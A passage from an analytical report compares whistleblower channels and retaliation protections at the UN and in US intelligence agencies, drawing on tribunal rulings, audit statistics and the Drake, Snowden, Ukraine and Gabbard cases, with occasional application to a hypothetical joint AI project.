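The periods for a case that goes straight to OIOS add up to 210 days, compared with 540 for a US clearance case. The UN total understates how long a case can take, because the two longest periods are only targets and the total excludes the time needed to collect the information and study the OIOS report. No step requires management to give the procurement officer her functions back, and an External Review Panel can't require it either.

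### What the tribunals can order

UN staff can take their case to a court, unlike most intelligence employees with a clearance dispute. The UN Dispute Tribunal hears challenges to disciplinary measures and to administrative decisions that allegedly broke the terms of a person's appointment. The procurement officer can challenge the loss of her functions as retaliatory. If the Ethics Office recommends restoring them and her department head refuses or does nothing, she can challenge that too. She cannot challenge the recommendations of the Ethics Office or the alternate chair, because under the bulletin these are not administrative decisions.

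Before a staff member can sue over most decisions, she has to ask management to re-examine them, normally within 60 days. The bulletin does not suspend that deadline while the Ethics Office considers her case. If she waits for the office to finish, she will probably lose the right to challenge the original decision, so she needs to start both procedures at about the same time.

Under its statute, the Dispute Tribunal can cancel a decision or order the UN to do what it should have done. When the case concerns an appointment, a promotion or a termination, the judges must also set a sum that the UN may pay instead, which makes reinstatement optional. The tribunal can also award compensation for harm if there is evidence of it. In exceptional cases the judges may exceed the usual cap of two years' net base salary if they explain why. They may not award punitive damages.

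The Appeals Tribunal corrects errors of law and procedure, as well as errors of fact that led to a manifestly unreasonable decision. Its judgments are final. In one case summarized by the UN, it approved a more generous award because the UN was unlikely to carry out a reinstatement order. It also upheld the refusal of damages for moral harm, such as distress, because nothing corroborated the claim.

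The UN Dispute Tribunal's *Judgment No. UNDT/2025/039* (2025) gives an idea of what a successful whistleblower can expect. It concerned a senior investment officer at the UN pension fund whose new supervisor had restricted his part of the portfolio. The tribunal found that the UN had dismissed him for warning about risky changes in investment policy, according to *A Tribunal Judgment Throws Light on a Deeper Management Issue at UNJSPF* (2025), a post on XUNICEF News and Views, a blog for former UNICEF staff. The post reports that the judges ordered the UN to reinstate him or pay 24 months' net base salary, plus $40,000 for moral harm and violations of due process, and calls this one of the strongest remedies in recent rulings.

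The judges rule on what the UN did to the employee. They cannot order the UN to cancel a fraudulent contract or, in a joint AI project, to withdraw a dangerous model. They also cannot discipline the manager who retaliated, but they can refer the case to the Secretary-General.

### Confidentiality without criminal law

The UN has no criminal law of its own, so the worst penalty it can impose for a leak is dismissal. Officials do enforce confidentiality. The UN Dispute Tribunal's *Judgment No. UNDT/2023/123* (2023) describes a woman who had accused a former High Commissioner for Human Rights of misconduct and had told member states and the press about her complaints. The Under-Secretary-General for management told her that an internal panel had found insufficient evidence and that she was not authorized to share the complaints. The charges against the pension fund's deputy director included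 trying to disclose sensitive information and influence member states. They also included harassment and misuse of UN property, so her case does not show that she would have lost her job for a leak alone. The Dispute Tribunal rejected her challenge, and she appealed.

UN staff who leak information may still face proceedings in a national court, because their immunity covers only official acts. An employee who gave an internal file to a reporter could argue that her duty required her to expose misconduct, but the UN could reply that leaking was not part of her job. The Secretary-General can also waive immunity that would impede the course of justice. Her immunity would therefore depend partly on the UN.

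An engineer on a joint AI project could still be prosecuted at home under national secrecy laws if she revealed classified data or model components that a member government had supplied and cleared her to handle. She would be safer revealing material that the project had produced itself, unless the founding treaty required each government to punish leaks. The treaty probably would require this if the project depended on military secrets, and staff would then face much the same risk of prosecution as intelligence employees.

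Immunity also protects the people the procurement officer accuses, as it protected the three former officials in *Brzak*. The General Assembly is still considering how to hold UN officials criminally accountable, and the Ethics Office took part in that work in 2025. If she proves fraud, the UN can dismiss the culprit, but a national prosecutor may need the UN's cooperation to charge him.

### How independent the Ethics Office is

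The Secretary-General writes the policy. Under the terms of reference in the UN's *Ethics Office* (2005), he also appoints the head of the office that applies it, who is accountable to him. The office's annual report originally reached the General Assembly, where all member states sit, through the Secretary-General. In resolution 77/278, the Assembly let the office present the report directly. The UN Ethics Office's *Documents and Resources* lists the reports up to 2021 as the Secretary-General's and those from 2022 on as the office's own. The Assembly can now read criticism that the Secretary-General has not approved, but a whistleblower still depends on an office head whom he appointed.

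The alternate chair is independent of the whistleblower's managers but is a close colleague of the director whose decisions the alternate reviews. In 2025 the ethics adviser of UN Women held the position for six months, followed by the director of the ethics office at the UN Development Programme. The director of the Secretariat's Ethics Office chairs the same panel and reviews decisions made by the other members' offices, so the officials review one another's work. The UN Joint Inspection Unit (2018), which evaluates organizations across the UN system, criticized many of them for having no external and independent appeal when an ethics office finds no prima facie case. It warned that this makes the ethics office the final judge in practice.

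In 2019 Emma Reilly, who worked for the UN human rights office, asked for protection from retaliation. She also asked for an outside body to consider her request, because she believed that the entire Ethics Panel had a conflict of interest. Under the bulletin, the director of the Ethics Office decides whether he has a conflict. Two days later the office replied that it had none, according to the UN Appeals Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2025-UNAT-1559* (2025). That month it accepted that one of her reports was a protected activity, but it found no prima facie link between that report and the transfer she was complaining about. She then asked the alternate chair for a review, the only one that binds the Ethics Office. The tribunal's *Judgment No. 2025-UNAT-1560* (2025) concerns her challenge to a later decision to revise the alternate chair's findings and recommendations.

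Member states have some outside influence because they fund the UN. US law has tied part of the country's contribution to the UN's protection of whistleblowers. In a statement published by the UNCAC Coalition (2017), a network of anti-corruption groups, critics said that the January 2017 bulletin closed gaps but did not go far enough to justify full payment, and that its value would depend on enforcement. Governments that funded a joint AI project could set similar conditions, although one that wanted the project to move fast might prefer not to.

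### What changed after 2005

The 2005 bulletin, ST/SGB/2005/21, was in force in 2014, when Anders Kompass gave the French authorities an internal UN report on the sexual abuse of children by French soldiers. Like its successors, it required the administration to justify its actions by clear and convincing evidence, and it allowed staff to report to outsiders on the same conditions. It did not provide for the alternate chair to review a finding that there was no prima facie case. Nor did it require the UN to tell a whistleblower whether it had disciplined the person who retaliated.

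The January 2017 bulletin made one change that bears directly on Kompass's case, more than any other. According to UN News, the policy now covered reports of wrongdoing by contractors, "non-UN peacekeepers and others" as well as by staff. The French soldiers were not under UN command, so a staff member who reported them today would have a much better claim to have engaged in a protected activity. If he went to the French government, as Kompass did, he would still have to show that he could not have used the UN's internal channels.

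## What audits and official statistics show

The UN Ethics Office publishes figures on five years of retaliation cases in one table. In the United States, the inspectors general of different agencies publish their figures separately and classify some of them. The broadest outside audit of the US system covers complaints from 2016 to 2018.

### Urgent concerns

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community received seven urgent-concern complaints and forwarded none of them to Congress. It gave these reasons:

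| Allegation | Why the office did not forward it |
|---|---|
| A former intelligence employee told a subordinate to collect intelligence on Americans | Not an urgent concern: no collection took place, and witnesses contradicted the complainant |
| Employees of an intelligence agency used their authority arbitrarily | Not an urgent concern: the complainant was guessing at officials' motives and had no documents or witnesses |
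| An agency's equal-employment office mishandled a discrimination complaint and disclosed protected information | Not an urgent concern: an individual employment grievance |
| A defense contractor used Top Secret material in products it sold to foreign militaries | No standing: the complainant's employer was outside the intelligence community |
| An intelligence officer wrongly refused to convene an External Review Panel | No standing |
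| An intelligence employee abused authority and misused intelligence functions | The complainant no longer intended to tell Congress |
| Not published | Still under review on March 31, 2026 |

The office wrote these summaries itself, and the complainants' own accounts are not public. Judging by the summaries, most of the decisions look reasonable. The decision on the review panel complaint, which a former employee filed, is harder to accept. The office did not explain why this person lacked standing, but the refusal of a panel probably came after the person had left, too late for the procedure to cover it. If so, someone who loses her job and is then refused a panel cannot report the refusal to Congress as an urgent concern. The complaint also concerned a program that the office runs itself. The office later reviewed the program, and in February 2026 it moved the work from its investigators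 to its lawyers.

The outcome was different a year earlier. Between October 2024 and March 2025, the same office received three complaints (IC IG, 2025). One person had not meant to file an urgent concern. The office judged the other two complaints urgent but not credible, yet both still reached the intelligence committees. Ten complaints across the two periods are too few to show a trend. A new inspector general, Christopher Fox, took over between the two periods, but the figures cannot show whether he reads the definition of an urgent concern more strictly.

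Despite the zero, at least one urgent-concern complaint did reach Congress in those six months. The complaint against Tulsi Gabbard dated from May 2025, so it is not among the seven. According to KRDO, a Colorado news station, Fox's predecessor had concluded that it would be an urgent concern if true, but could not at first determine whether it was credible. The "Gang of 8", the senior members of Congress who receive the most sensitive intelligence briefings, got access to it early in 2026.

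The latest report listed by the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community is the one for October–March. The figures for April to September 2026 are not yet due. The inspector general has until October 31 to send them to the Director of National Intelligence, who then has 30 days to pass them to Congress.

### Retaliation claims and review panels

In the same half-year the inspector general's office closed six retaliation investigations and partly upheld one complaint, from an employee of the Director's office who complained of unpaid work and two denied promotions after a protected disclosure. It sent that case to the Director's chief operating officer with one recommendation, which it did not describe. The office rejected the other five claims, including two from CIA employees who said the agency had punished them for disclosures that included urgent-concern complaints.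 Four of the six case numbers begin with 23, which suggests the office opened those cases in 2023 and took about two years or longer to finish them.

The office is slow to close requests for External Review Panels. It had 27 under assessment at the end of March 2025 and 28 a year later. In the latest half-year it received five new requests and closed three, so at least 23 of the 28 had been waiting for six months or more. The guidance in force in 2020 gave the inspector general 45 days to decide whether to convene a panel, according to *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress. At three closures every six months, clearing the backlog would take more than four years even if nobody filed another request.

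Between October 2024 and March 2025, the IC IG reported no panel decisions. By March 2026 one panel was open, but the office was still waiting to learn who would sit on it. A new branch of the office is reviewing old matters to help the inspector general decide which ones to close administratively, so the backlog may shrink without a panel deciding the claims.

FBI employees have a separate procedure for retaliation complaints in the Justice Department. In fiscal year 2026 the department's Office of Professional Responsibility, with a full-time staff of 18, received 50 new retaliation complaints from FBI whistleblowers and closed 41 matters, according to CBS News' *Professional misconduct complaints against DOJ officials have increased by more than 50%*. Neither number shows how many complainants won. In 2015 GAO made eight recommendations on how the department handles these complaints, and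 by November 2019 the department had carried out two.

### Access to records

The law gives the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community "direct access" to all the information he needs, however secret it is, but he relies on the agencies for most of their records. His office warned Congress that this creates opportunities for concealment or obstruction, because the people under investigation may lead the unit that supplies the records. It also reported substantive delays during the half-year and put the details in the classified version of its report. The office wants secure systems that would let its own staff retrieve records, but these still have to be built and funded.

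The office can issue subpoenas but issued none in either half-year. It cannot execute search warrants or make arrests and has asked Congress for both powers. It oversees about 120,000 people and programs that cost roughly $100 billion a year.

Poor access to documents also limits what the urgent-concern figures can prove. The inspector general rejected two of the seven complaints partly because no documents supported them, but he may not be able to tell a document that never existed from one the agency has not handed over. There is no evidence that anyone withheld documents in those two cases. Still, an inspector general investigating a secret AI project would face the same uncertainty if the project's leaders controlled the servers holding the test results.

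Nobody has a reliable count of whistleblower complaints across the intelligence agencies. In 2019 Congress told the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community to set up a system through which the other inspectors general would notify him of the complaints they receive. Only a few of their offices take part, and his office says their manually compiled reports are neither timely nor detailed enough to meet the law's requirements. Complaints to his own hotline are a poor substitute for a full count. The hotline logged 318 in the latest half-year, nearly double the 169 of a year earlier, but 101 came from members of the public and 111 from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, while only 14 came from the CIA and 17 from the NSA.

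### The 2020 audit

GAO examined six inspector general offices: the community-wide one and those of the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office. The offices received 5,794 complaints in the two years to September 2018 and opened 960 investigations, or about one for every six complaints. An office may decline to investigate because a complaint lacks credibility or detail, or because it belongs elsewhere. These figures cover complaints of every kind, so they don't show how often the offices investigated employees' allegations of retaliation.

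By August 2019 the offices had closed 873 of the 960 investigations. Investigations took an average of 113 days at the fastest office and 410 at the slowest. The 87 still open were 589 days old on average. Four offices aimed to finish within 180 days or less. The inspectors general for the intelligence community and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had set no targets beyond the legal deadlines, so complainants there had no other guide to how long an investigation should take.

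The auditors also found that three offices, including the NSA's and the one covering the whole intelligence community, had no documented training requirements tied to the skills their investigators needed. Only the CIA's office routinely had outsiders review the quality of its investigations, and only the Defense Intelligence Agency's routinely did internal reviews. In retaliation cases, three offices did not consistently record that they had told complainants their case was closed. Complainants who aren't told may not know they can appeal. GAO made 23 recommendations, and the offices agreed with them.

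The audit is strong evidence about procedure. GAO analyzed the offices' own case data, interviewed all 39 investigators with experience of retaliation or senior-official cases, and read 28 case files. It checked whether investigators had followed good practice in those cases but did not judge whether their conclusions were correct. The public version leaves out some agencies' statistics because the agencies considered them sensitive.

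Some things have improved since. The community-wide office closed no retaliation or senior-official investigations between October 2016 and March 2018, but it closed six retaliation cases in the latest half-year.

### The review that found one success in 190 complaints

In October 2016 the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community began what it described as the first independent check on how the agencies' own inspectors general were applying President Obama's 2012 ban on retaliation against whistleblowers. Six inspectors visited the agencies and collected their case figures. The office stopped the review in April 2017 and never published it. Most of what is known about it comes from The Daily Beast, which saw internal memos and interviewed former officials.

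Six agencies received 190 allegations of retaliation from 2010 through 2016. Their inspectors general investigated 61 and ruled 57 of those unsubstantiated. They found for the complainant in only one, a Defense Intelligence Agency case that took 742 days. The outcomes of the other three are unexplained, and some may still have been open. One complaint from 2010 still had no ruling. The CIA received 62 of the allegations, investigated 13 and passed 21 to other offices, mostly the one that handles discrimination complaints.

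The inspectors also looked for causes and found that investigators in the agencies were unsure what standard of proof applied, and that most of their manuals covered retaliation only briefly. The investigators' offices were judged mainly on how much money they saved the government, while a successful whistleblower could cost it back pay and legal fees. Some investigators complained that retaliation cases took too long and were too hard to prove.

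Then the office discovered that one of the six inspectors was suing the CIA for retaliation. The court papers call him James Pars, an alias the CIA assigned him. He had complained that his superior at a base in a war zone was taking staff on needless errands through areas under rocket fire. The CIA sent him home early, and he filed a retaliation complaint in April 2015. He still had no decision, and so had nothing to appeal to an External Review Panel, when he sued in December 2016, two months into the review. He did not tell his managers on the review about the lawsuit.

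Wayne Stone, the acting head of the office, sent Pars back to the CIA. The next day he halted the whole review and locked away its data, saying that Pars had tainted it. Rob Johnson, a former deputy head of the office, agreed that Pars should not have been on the team, but said that one inspector could do almost nothing to distort a report built on verifiable numbers. Some former officials believed that Stone had used the conflict of interest as a pretext to bury unwelcome results. The office declined to comment.

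Johnson's argument about the count is persuasive. Pars could not interview anyone inside the CIA, because inspectors on loan from an agency had to stay out of interviews there. Excluding the CIA's complaints leaves 128 allegations and 48 investigations, still with only one success. According to a memo of a planning meeting, the office's general counsel had also pressed the inspectors to finish quickly with a positive conclusion, to help the 2012 directive survive the change of president.

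The review's broader conclusions deserve less weight. According to one leaked memo, a complainant had a "minimal chance" of a timely and complete decision, and a person familiar with the review told The Daily Beast that Pars had written the memo. The inspectors general under review never received a final report they could dispute. When a senator asked the acting inspector general of the CIA about the memo in October 2017, he said he had not heard of it. The 190 allegations also include some from before October 2012, when the ban did not yet exist. The count leaves out appeals, and in at least one case a review panel overturned an inspector general's ruling against a whistleblower.

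### The UN's figures

The UN Ethics Office received 284 enquiries about retaliation in 2025. Of these, 182 were requests for advice and 72 were requests for protection that led to a preliminary review. Another 20 asked its director to review decisions by other UN ethics offices. The remaining 10 were referrals from the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) to prevent retaliation before it happened. The office's figures for the past five years are:

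| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiries | 128 | 139 | 184 | 219 | 284 | 954 |
| Preliminary reviews opened | 37 | 50 | 54 | 56 | 72 | 269 |
| Preliminary reviews completed | 34 | 45 | 40 | 55 | 49 | 223 |
| Prima facie cases | 3 | 11 | 3 | 12 | 10 | 39 |
| Findings of retaliation | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 14 |

The office found a prima facie case in 17 percent of the reviews it completed. The 14 findings of retaliation equal 6 percent of the completed reviews, but that is not the success rate of any one group of people, because each row counts what the office did in a given year, whenever the case began. In 2023, for example, the office found retaliation in four cases but identified only three prima facie cases. Of the five findings in 2025, three concerned cases opened in 2023 and one a case opened in 2024. The three people whose cases opened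 in 2023 waited more than a year for a result, although the target for the OIOS investigation is 120 days.

Some of the 14 findings may likewise come from cases opened before 2021. But 22 of the 39 prima facie cases date from 2024 and 2025, and OIOS has probably not finished investigating all of them. The best measure of what happens after an investigation comes from the 10 reports the office received in 2025. It found retaliation in five of them.

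The office also reported that it completed every preliminary review within 30 days. But the 30 days exclude time spent waiting for a manager to send documents, so a complainant could wait months without the office missing its target. The table gives 55 completed reviews for 2024, but a chart in the same report gives 46.

Reviews by the Ethics Panel offer some check on these decisions. The panel's chair overturned three of 30 decisions by other UN ethics offices between 2021 and 2024, and four of 10 in 2025. For decisions by the Secretariat's own office, the annual table lists six reversals by alternate chairs in five years and none for 2025, but a note below it lists two reversals in 2025 of decisions that staff had contested in earlier years.

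A reversal means that a second official read the file differently, but it does not establish retaliation. The reversals do show that the panel's members are willing to overrule one another, which partly eases the worry that colleagues will protect each other. They do not address the UN Joint Inspection Unit's 2018 criticism that many organizations had no external and independent appeal. The increase to four reversals in 10 could mean that the chair has become stricter or that the other offices' decisions have become worse.

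### Why the two success rates cannot be compared

It is tempting to set 1 in 190 beside 14 in 223 and conclude that a UN whistleblower is about 12 times as likely to win. But the 190 are all the allegations that the US agencies received, including those they never investigated or had not yet decided. The 223 are only the UN cases in which the Ethics Office completed a preliminary review. The results change a good deal with the choice of denominator:

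| Findings of retaliation as a share of | Six US agencies, 2010–2016 | UN Ethics Office, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims received | 1 of 190 (0.5%) | 14 of 269 (5%) |
| Cases accepted for investigation | 1 of 61 (2%) | 14 of 39 (36%) |

The UN's share is higher in both rows. This may be because the burden of proof shifts to UN management once a case reaches investigation, whereas investigators in the US agencies did not agree on what standard to use. But the years do not overlap, and UN cases go to investigation only after the Ethics Office has found a prima facie case, which raises the share of successes among the cases investigated.

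The figures also do not show how many of the claims were justified. In one case that IC IG closed, an employee of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency alleged eight acts of retaliation that ended in dismissal. Five of the eight had happened before the employee made the protected disclosure, and the employee could produce no evidence for two of the others. A single success might be close to the right number if most of the 190 allegations were like that, but if most were well founded, the agencies failed nearly everyone. To find out, someone independent would have to re-examine a sample of the rejected claims. The Ethics Panel re-examines rejected claims for UN staff who ask. The External Review Panels should do the same for US intelligence employees, but they have decided too few cases to show how many rejected claims were justified.

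None of these totals include people who never complain. The 72 requests for protection in 2025 came from a workforce of about 46,800, or roughly one request for every 650 people. Enquiries have more than doubled since 2021, which could mean more retaliation or more trust in the office. The office credits its outreach for the growing demand for its advice.

At the UN's 2025 rate, the 2,000 staff of a joint AI project would make about three requests for protection a year. That is too few for the governments behind the project to tell from its statistics whether its channels worked, and a year without complaints would prove very little. The governments would have to look at individual cases, which, unlike the totals, can also show whether the people who won got their jobs back and whether the misconduct they reported stopped.

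## Four cases from US intelligence agencies

Thomas Drake, an NSA executive, tried official channels before he spoke to a reporter. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, went to reporters and, according to the government, never seriously tried official channels. The other two whistleblowers, whose identities the government has not confirmed, filed urgent-concern complaints in 2019 and 2025.

### Thomas Drake

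Drake joined the NSA as a senior executive in 2001. He came to believe the agency was wasting huge sums on Trailblazer, a system contractors were building to sift digital communications. NSA staff had already built a much cheaper tool, ThinThread, which had stronger privacy safeguards for Americans. He also objected to the warrantless surveillance the agency began after the September 11 attacks.

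Drake raised his concerns with his superiors, the NSA's inspector general and staff of the congressional intelligence committees. In September 2002 three former NSA employees and a former congressional aide asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate Trailblazer, and Drake became a main source for that inquiry. A lawyer who represented him counts him among the first people to use the 1998 Act (*Tulsi Gabbard’s conflict of interest — and hypocrisy*, Salon, 2026).

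The Pentagon's inspector general finished a classified report in late 2004 that supported much of the criticism of Trailblazer. The NSA did not abandon the program until 2006, after spending more than a billion dollars on it. Drake's complaint had reached an independent official who largely agreed with it, but an inspector general can only recommend changes.

In 2006 Drake began corresponding by encrypted email with Siobhan Gorman of *The Baltimore Sun*, who published a series of articles on the NSA's mismanagement. He has always said that he gave her only unclassified information. In November 2007 FBI agents searched his home while investigating a different leak, about the warrantless surveillance. He left the agency in 2008.

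A grand jury indicted Drake in April 2010 on ten counts, five of them under the Espionage Act, with a combined maximum of 35 years in prison. Prosecutors charged him with keeping five classified documents at home, obstructing justice and lying to the FBI, but not with passing secrets to Gorman. His lawyers argued that some of the papers were left over from his cooperation with the inspector general. The NSA declassified one of the five soon after the indictment, and a former head of the government's classification oversight office said that it should never have been secret.

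The case collapsed in June 2011, days before the trial. After the judge ruled on how much the jury would need to see, prosecutors withdrew several documents rather than reveal their contents. They dropped all ten counts in return for Drake's guilty plea to a misdemeanor, exceeding authorized use of a government computer. The judge sentenced him to a year's probation and 240 hours of community service, and criticized the government for taking more than two years after the search to indict him. By then Drake had lost his career and was working in an Apple store.

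The harm Drake suffered from his official complaints is hard to separate from the harm he suffered from his contact with Gorman. Without that contact, he might never have faced a criminal charge. But John Crane, a former senior official in the Pentagon inspector general's office, alleged in 2016 that colleagues had given Drake's name to the Justice Department and that the office had improperly destroyed documents relevant to Drake's defense. Crane had lost his own job there and had a grievance, so his word alone is not conclusive. If Crane was right, Drake's cooperation with a confidential inquiry helped make him a suspect.

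### Edward Snowden

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing classified documents that Snowden had copied while working for NSA contractors in Hawaii. The first document showed that the agency was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, showing who called whom, when and for how long. Snowden had flown to Hong Kong to meet the journalists. US prosecutors charged him with theft of government property and two offenses under the Espionage Act. He went on to Russia, which gave him citizenship in 2022.

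Snowden says he raised his concerns with more than ten officials before he left. The NSA said it had found only one relevant email, from April 2013, and published it. In it, Snowden asked the agency's lawyers whether an executive order could override a statute. A lawyer answered that it could not and invited him to call with further questions. Snowden's email does not mention phone records or allege any wrongdoing. He replied that the NSA's release was incomplete, but he has not produced a written complaint.

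In a bipartisan 2016 report, the House Intelligence Committee said it had found no evidence that Snowden had taken his concerns to any oversight official. It called him a disgruntled employee who had begun copying documents in bulk soon after a dispute with his managers, and said that most of what he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who received the documents, disputed several of the committee's claims about Snowden's biography. However, the public evidence favors the government's position that Snowden did not make a formal complaint.

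Snowden would have had no clear remedy if he had filed a formal complaint in 2013 and his employer had dismissed him for it, although the committee maintained that the law would have protected him if he had gone to Congress. He could have filed an urgent-concern complaint, because the 1998 Act covers contractors' employees, but President Obama's 2012 directive against retaliation was written for government employees. Congress addressed the gap for contractors only in early 2018, as the Congressional Research Service noted.

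Obama pointed to his directive when Snowden said he had not trusted the official channels. The first public cases to test the new appeals system gave employees little reason for confidence. The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, I. Charles McCullough, sent two retaliation claims back to the agencies that had rejected them, according to *Pentagon, CIA Instructed to Reinvestigate Whistleblower Cases*, a McClatchy report reprinted by Truthout.

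One appeal came from John Reidy, a CIA contractor who said he had found flaws in a CIA program from 2006 onward and had lost his place on the contract for reporting them. He wrote that someone had told him "upwards of 70 percent of our operations had been compromised". He had to write the appeal in a secure facility without a lawyer, and his lawyer said the CIA would not let him attend an interview about the case. McCullough returned the claim because the CIA had not shown that its inspector general had completed the investigation the directive required. Months later the agency still had not replied. Yahoo News reported in 2018 that a flaw in the CIA's secret internet system for contacting its sources had exposed many of them in Iran and China, and that Reidy was among those who had warned about it. If that is correct, the CIA removed someone whose warning was right, and people later died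 because of the danger he had described.

The other claim came from Michael Helms, a civilian intelligence officer for the Army. A roadside bomb wounded him in Iraq in 2004, and an Army hospital at first refused to treat him because he was not a soldier. He complained to Congress, and the Army fired him. In 2010 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the firing was retaliation. The Army ignored the finding, and when Helms filed again, the inspector general's office dismissed his claim. Several officials told McClatchy that the office's senior staff had overruled its investigators. Helms said he was still waiting for justice a decade after he first complained.

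In the two orders, McCullough required only new investigations. He had not yet decided whether to convene an External Review Panel, so neither order was a panel decision. Reidy's claim at least suggests that a contractor could get a hearing under the directive, regardless of the protections in its text.

Even if nobody had retaliated against Snowden, an urgent-concern complaint about the phone records would have told the congressional intelligence committees little. They already knew about the collection, which a secret court had repeatedly approved, and they could have treated the complaint as a disagreement about policy. He would have had a stronger complaint about James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, who told a Senate hearing in March 2013 that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. A false statement to Congress about an intelligence activity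 is an urgent concern in its own right. But the complaint would have gone through Clapper, and the senators who had been briefed on the program already knew that his answer was wrong.

Snowden's disclosures stopped the main practice he objected to. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorize the bulk collection of phone records, and Congress ended it the following month. Other programs he revealed continued. His case is the clearest example of misconduct ending while the person who reported it suffered for it. His disclosures also had a downside that Drake's did not, because they exposed foreign intelligence operations along with the phone records program. An AI engineer would be in a similar position if the project's overseers had seen the dangerous test results and accepted them, because she would have nobody left to tell inside the system.

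### The 2019 complaint about President Trump and Ukraine

On August 12, 2019, an intelligence employee sent an urgent-concern complaint to Michael Atkinson, then the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community. The employee wrote that President Trump had used his office to solicit foreign interference in the 2020 election, chiefly by pressing Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, to investigate Joe Biden. The employee also wrote that White House officials had restricted access to the record of a phone call between the two presidents. Much of this information came from the employee's colleagues.

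Atkinson judged the complaint urgent and credible and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, on August 26. Maguire should have forwarded it within seven days. He first asked the Justice Department's lawyers, who advised that it was not an urgent concern, so he held it back. They reasoned that the President is not a member of the intelligence community and that the call was not an intelligence activity. More than 60 inspectors general later signed a letter objecting that this advice would discourage whistleblowers.

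On September 9 Atkinson told the intelligence committees that a complaint existed, without describing it. Adam Schiff, the Democrat who chaired the House committee, subpoenaed it four days later, and newspapers soon reported that it concerned Trump and a foreign leader. The law allowed 21 days for the complaint to reach the committees, but they received it on September 25, 44 days after the employee filed it. The White House released its memorandum of the call the same day, and the complaint became public the next morning.

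The complaint did not need the press to reach an official who could act. Atkinson's notice and Schiff's subpoena came before the newspaper reports about the complaint's subject. It helped that the party opposing the President controlled the House and could issue subpoenas.

Two days after Atkinson's notice, the administration released nearly $400 million in military aid to Ukraine that it had been withholding. The complaint probably contributed to the release, since the White House already knew of it, but senators from both parties had also been pressing for the aid. Zelenskyy never announced the investigation that Trump wanted. Trump called his conversation with Zelenskyy "perfect". The House impeached him in December 2019, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020.

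Trump removed Atkinson in April 2020. He gave Congress the 30 days' notice the law required but put Atkinson on leave at once, so Congress had no chance to keep him in place. The next day Trump told reporters that Atkinson had done a terrible job and complained that he had taken the whistleblower's report to Congress. Atkinson said he had "faithfully discharged" his duties. The channel worked better in this case than in the other three, but the inspector general lost his job as a result.

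In April 2026 the administration reopened the matter. Tulsi Gabbard, by then Director of National Intelligence, released transcripts of Atkinson's testimony and notes of interviews with the whistleblower. She asked the Justice Department to investigate both Atkinson and the whistleblower, according to CBS News' *Gabbard sends criminal referrals to DOJ for whistleblower and watchdog*. She accused Atkinson of relying on second-hand evidence, and her office said he had not followed policy. *DNI Tulsi Gabbard sends criminal referral over Trump’s 2019 impeachment to Justice* (Cohen, Perez and Lyngaas, 2026) reported that when she was asked which laws they might have broken, she said she was leaving that to the department's lawyers.

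Gabbard was right that the complaint rested partly on second-hand information, as the employee had said in the complaint itself. But the statute does not require first-hand knowledge, and the White House's memorandum of the call confirmed the central claim that Trump had asked Zelenskyy to look into Biden. CBS News found no direct evidence of a crime in the files she released. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, predicted that the referral would come to nothing but would discourage others from going to Congress, which he suspected was its purpose.

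The retaliation rules barely address the risk of a criminal referral for using the official channel. They forbid dismissals and withdrawn clearances, but an employee who expects a visit from the FBI may be frightened without either. The referral came nearly seven years after the complaint, when a different administration might have been in office and the whistleblower might reasonably have thought the matter was over.

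### The 2025–2026 complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

When Gabbard made those referrals, she was herself the subject of an urgent-concern complaint from an intelligence agency employee who remains anonymous. The employee alleged that officials had restricted distribution of a highly classified intelligence report and that an agency's legal office had failed to report a potential crime to the Justice Department, both for political purposes.

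The intelligence report concerned an NSA intercept of a call in which two foreign nationals discussed someone close to Trump, according to CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*. News outlets have identified that person as Jared Kushner, the President's son-in-law, and said the call was about Iran. The complainant's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, says that Gabbard took a paper copy to the White House chief of staff and told the NSA to send the details only to her, bypassing the normal distribution. An intelligence official told CBS News that analysts could not tell whether the callers were gossiping or spreading disinformation. That could justify caution with the report, though analysts regularly circulate uncertain intelligence with a warning. Gabbard denies any wrongdoing.

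Most of the dates come from two letters. Christopher Fox, the current Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, wrote one to Congress, and CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* describes it step by step. Whistleblower Aid (2026), the legal nonprofit that represents the complainant, wrote the other to Gabbard's general counsel.

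| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-April 2025 | The complainant files a one-page complaint that leaves out the most sensitive details |
| May 21 | The complainant completes it with classified evidence that investigators had requested |
| June 4 | The acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, finds that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true but cannot determine whether they are credible |
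| June 6 | The complainant gives notice of a plan to contact the intelligence committees, and Johnson's office asks Gabbard's lawyers for security instructions |
| June 9 | After new evidence, Johnson finds the first allegation not credible and still cannot assess the second |
| October | Fox takes over as inspector general and gains access to the complaint late in the month |
| November 21 | The complainant's lawyers write to Gabbard and copy the committees |
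| December 1 | Gabbard's general counsel, Jack Dever, is first able to read the complaint |
| December 4 | Fox and Dever raise the missing instructions with Gabbard |
| January 30, 2026 | Gabbard gives Fox security instructions for sharing the complaint |
| February 2 | *The Wall Street Journal* reveals that the complaint exists, and Fox starts showing it to eight congressional leaders |
| February 24 | The complainant still has no instructions for contacting the committees |

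CBS News says that Fox carried the complaint to Congress on the evening of February 2, while Bertrand's *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* says the leaders got access the following day. Either way, delivery took just over eight months from the completed filing.

#### Was the complaint credible?

Republicans in Congress say the complaint was baseless. Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, read it and said he agreed with Johnson and Fox that it was not credible. He called the press coverage an attempt to smear Gabbard. Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate committee, saw the complaint as an effort by the President's critics to undermine policies they dislike.

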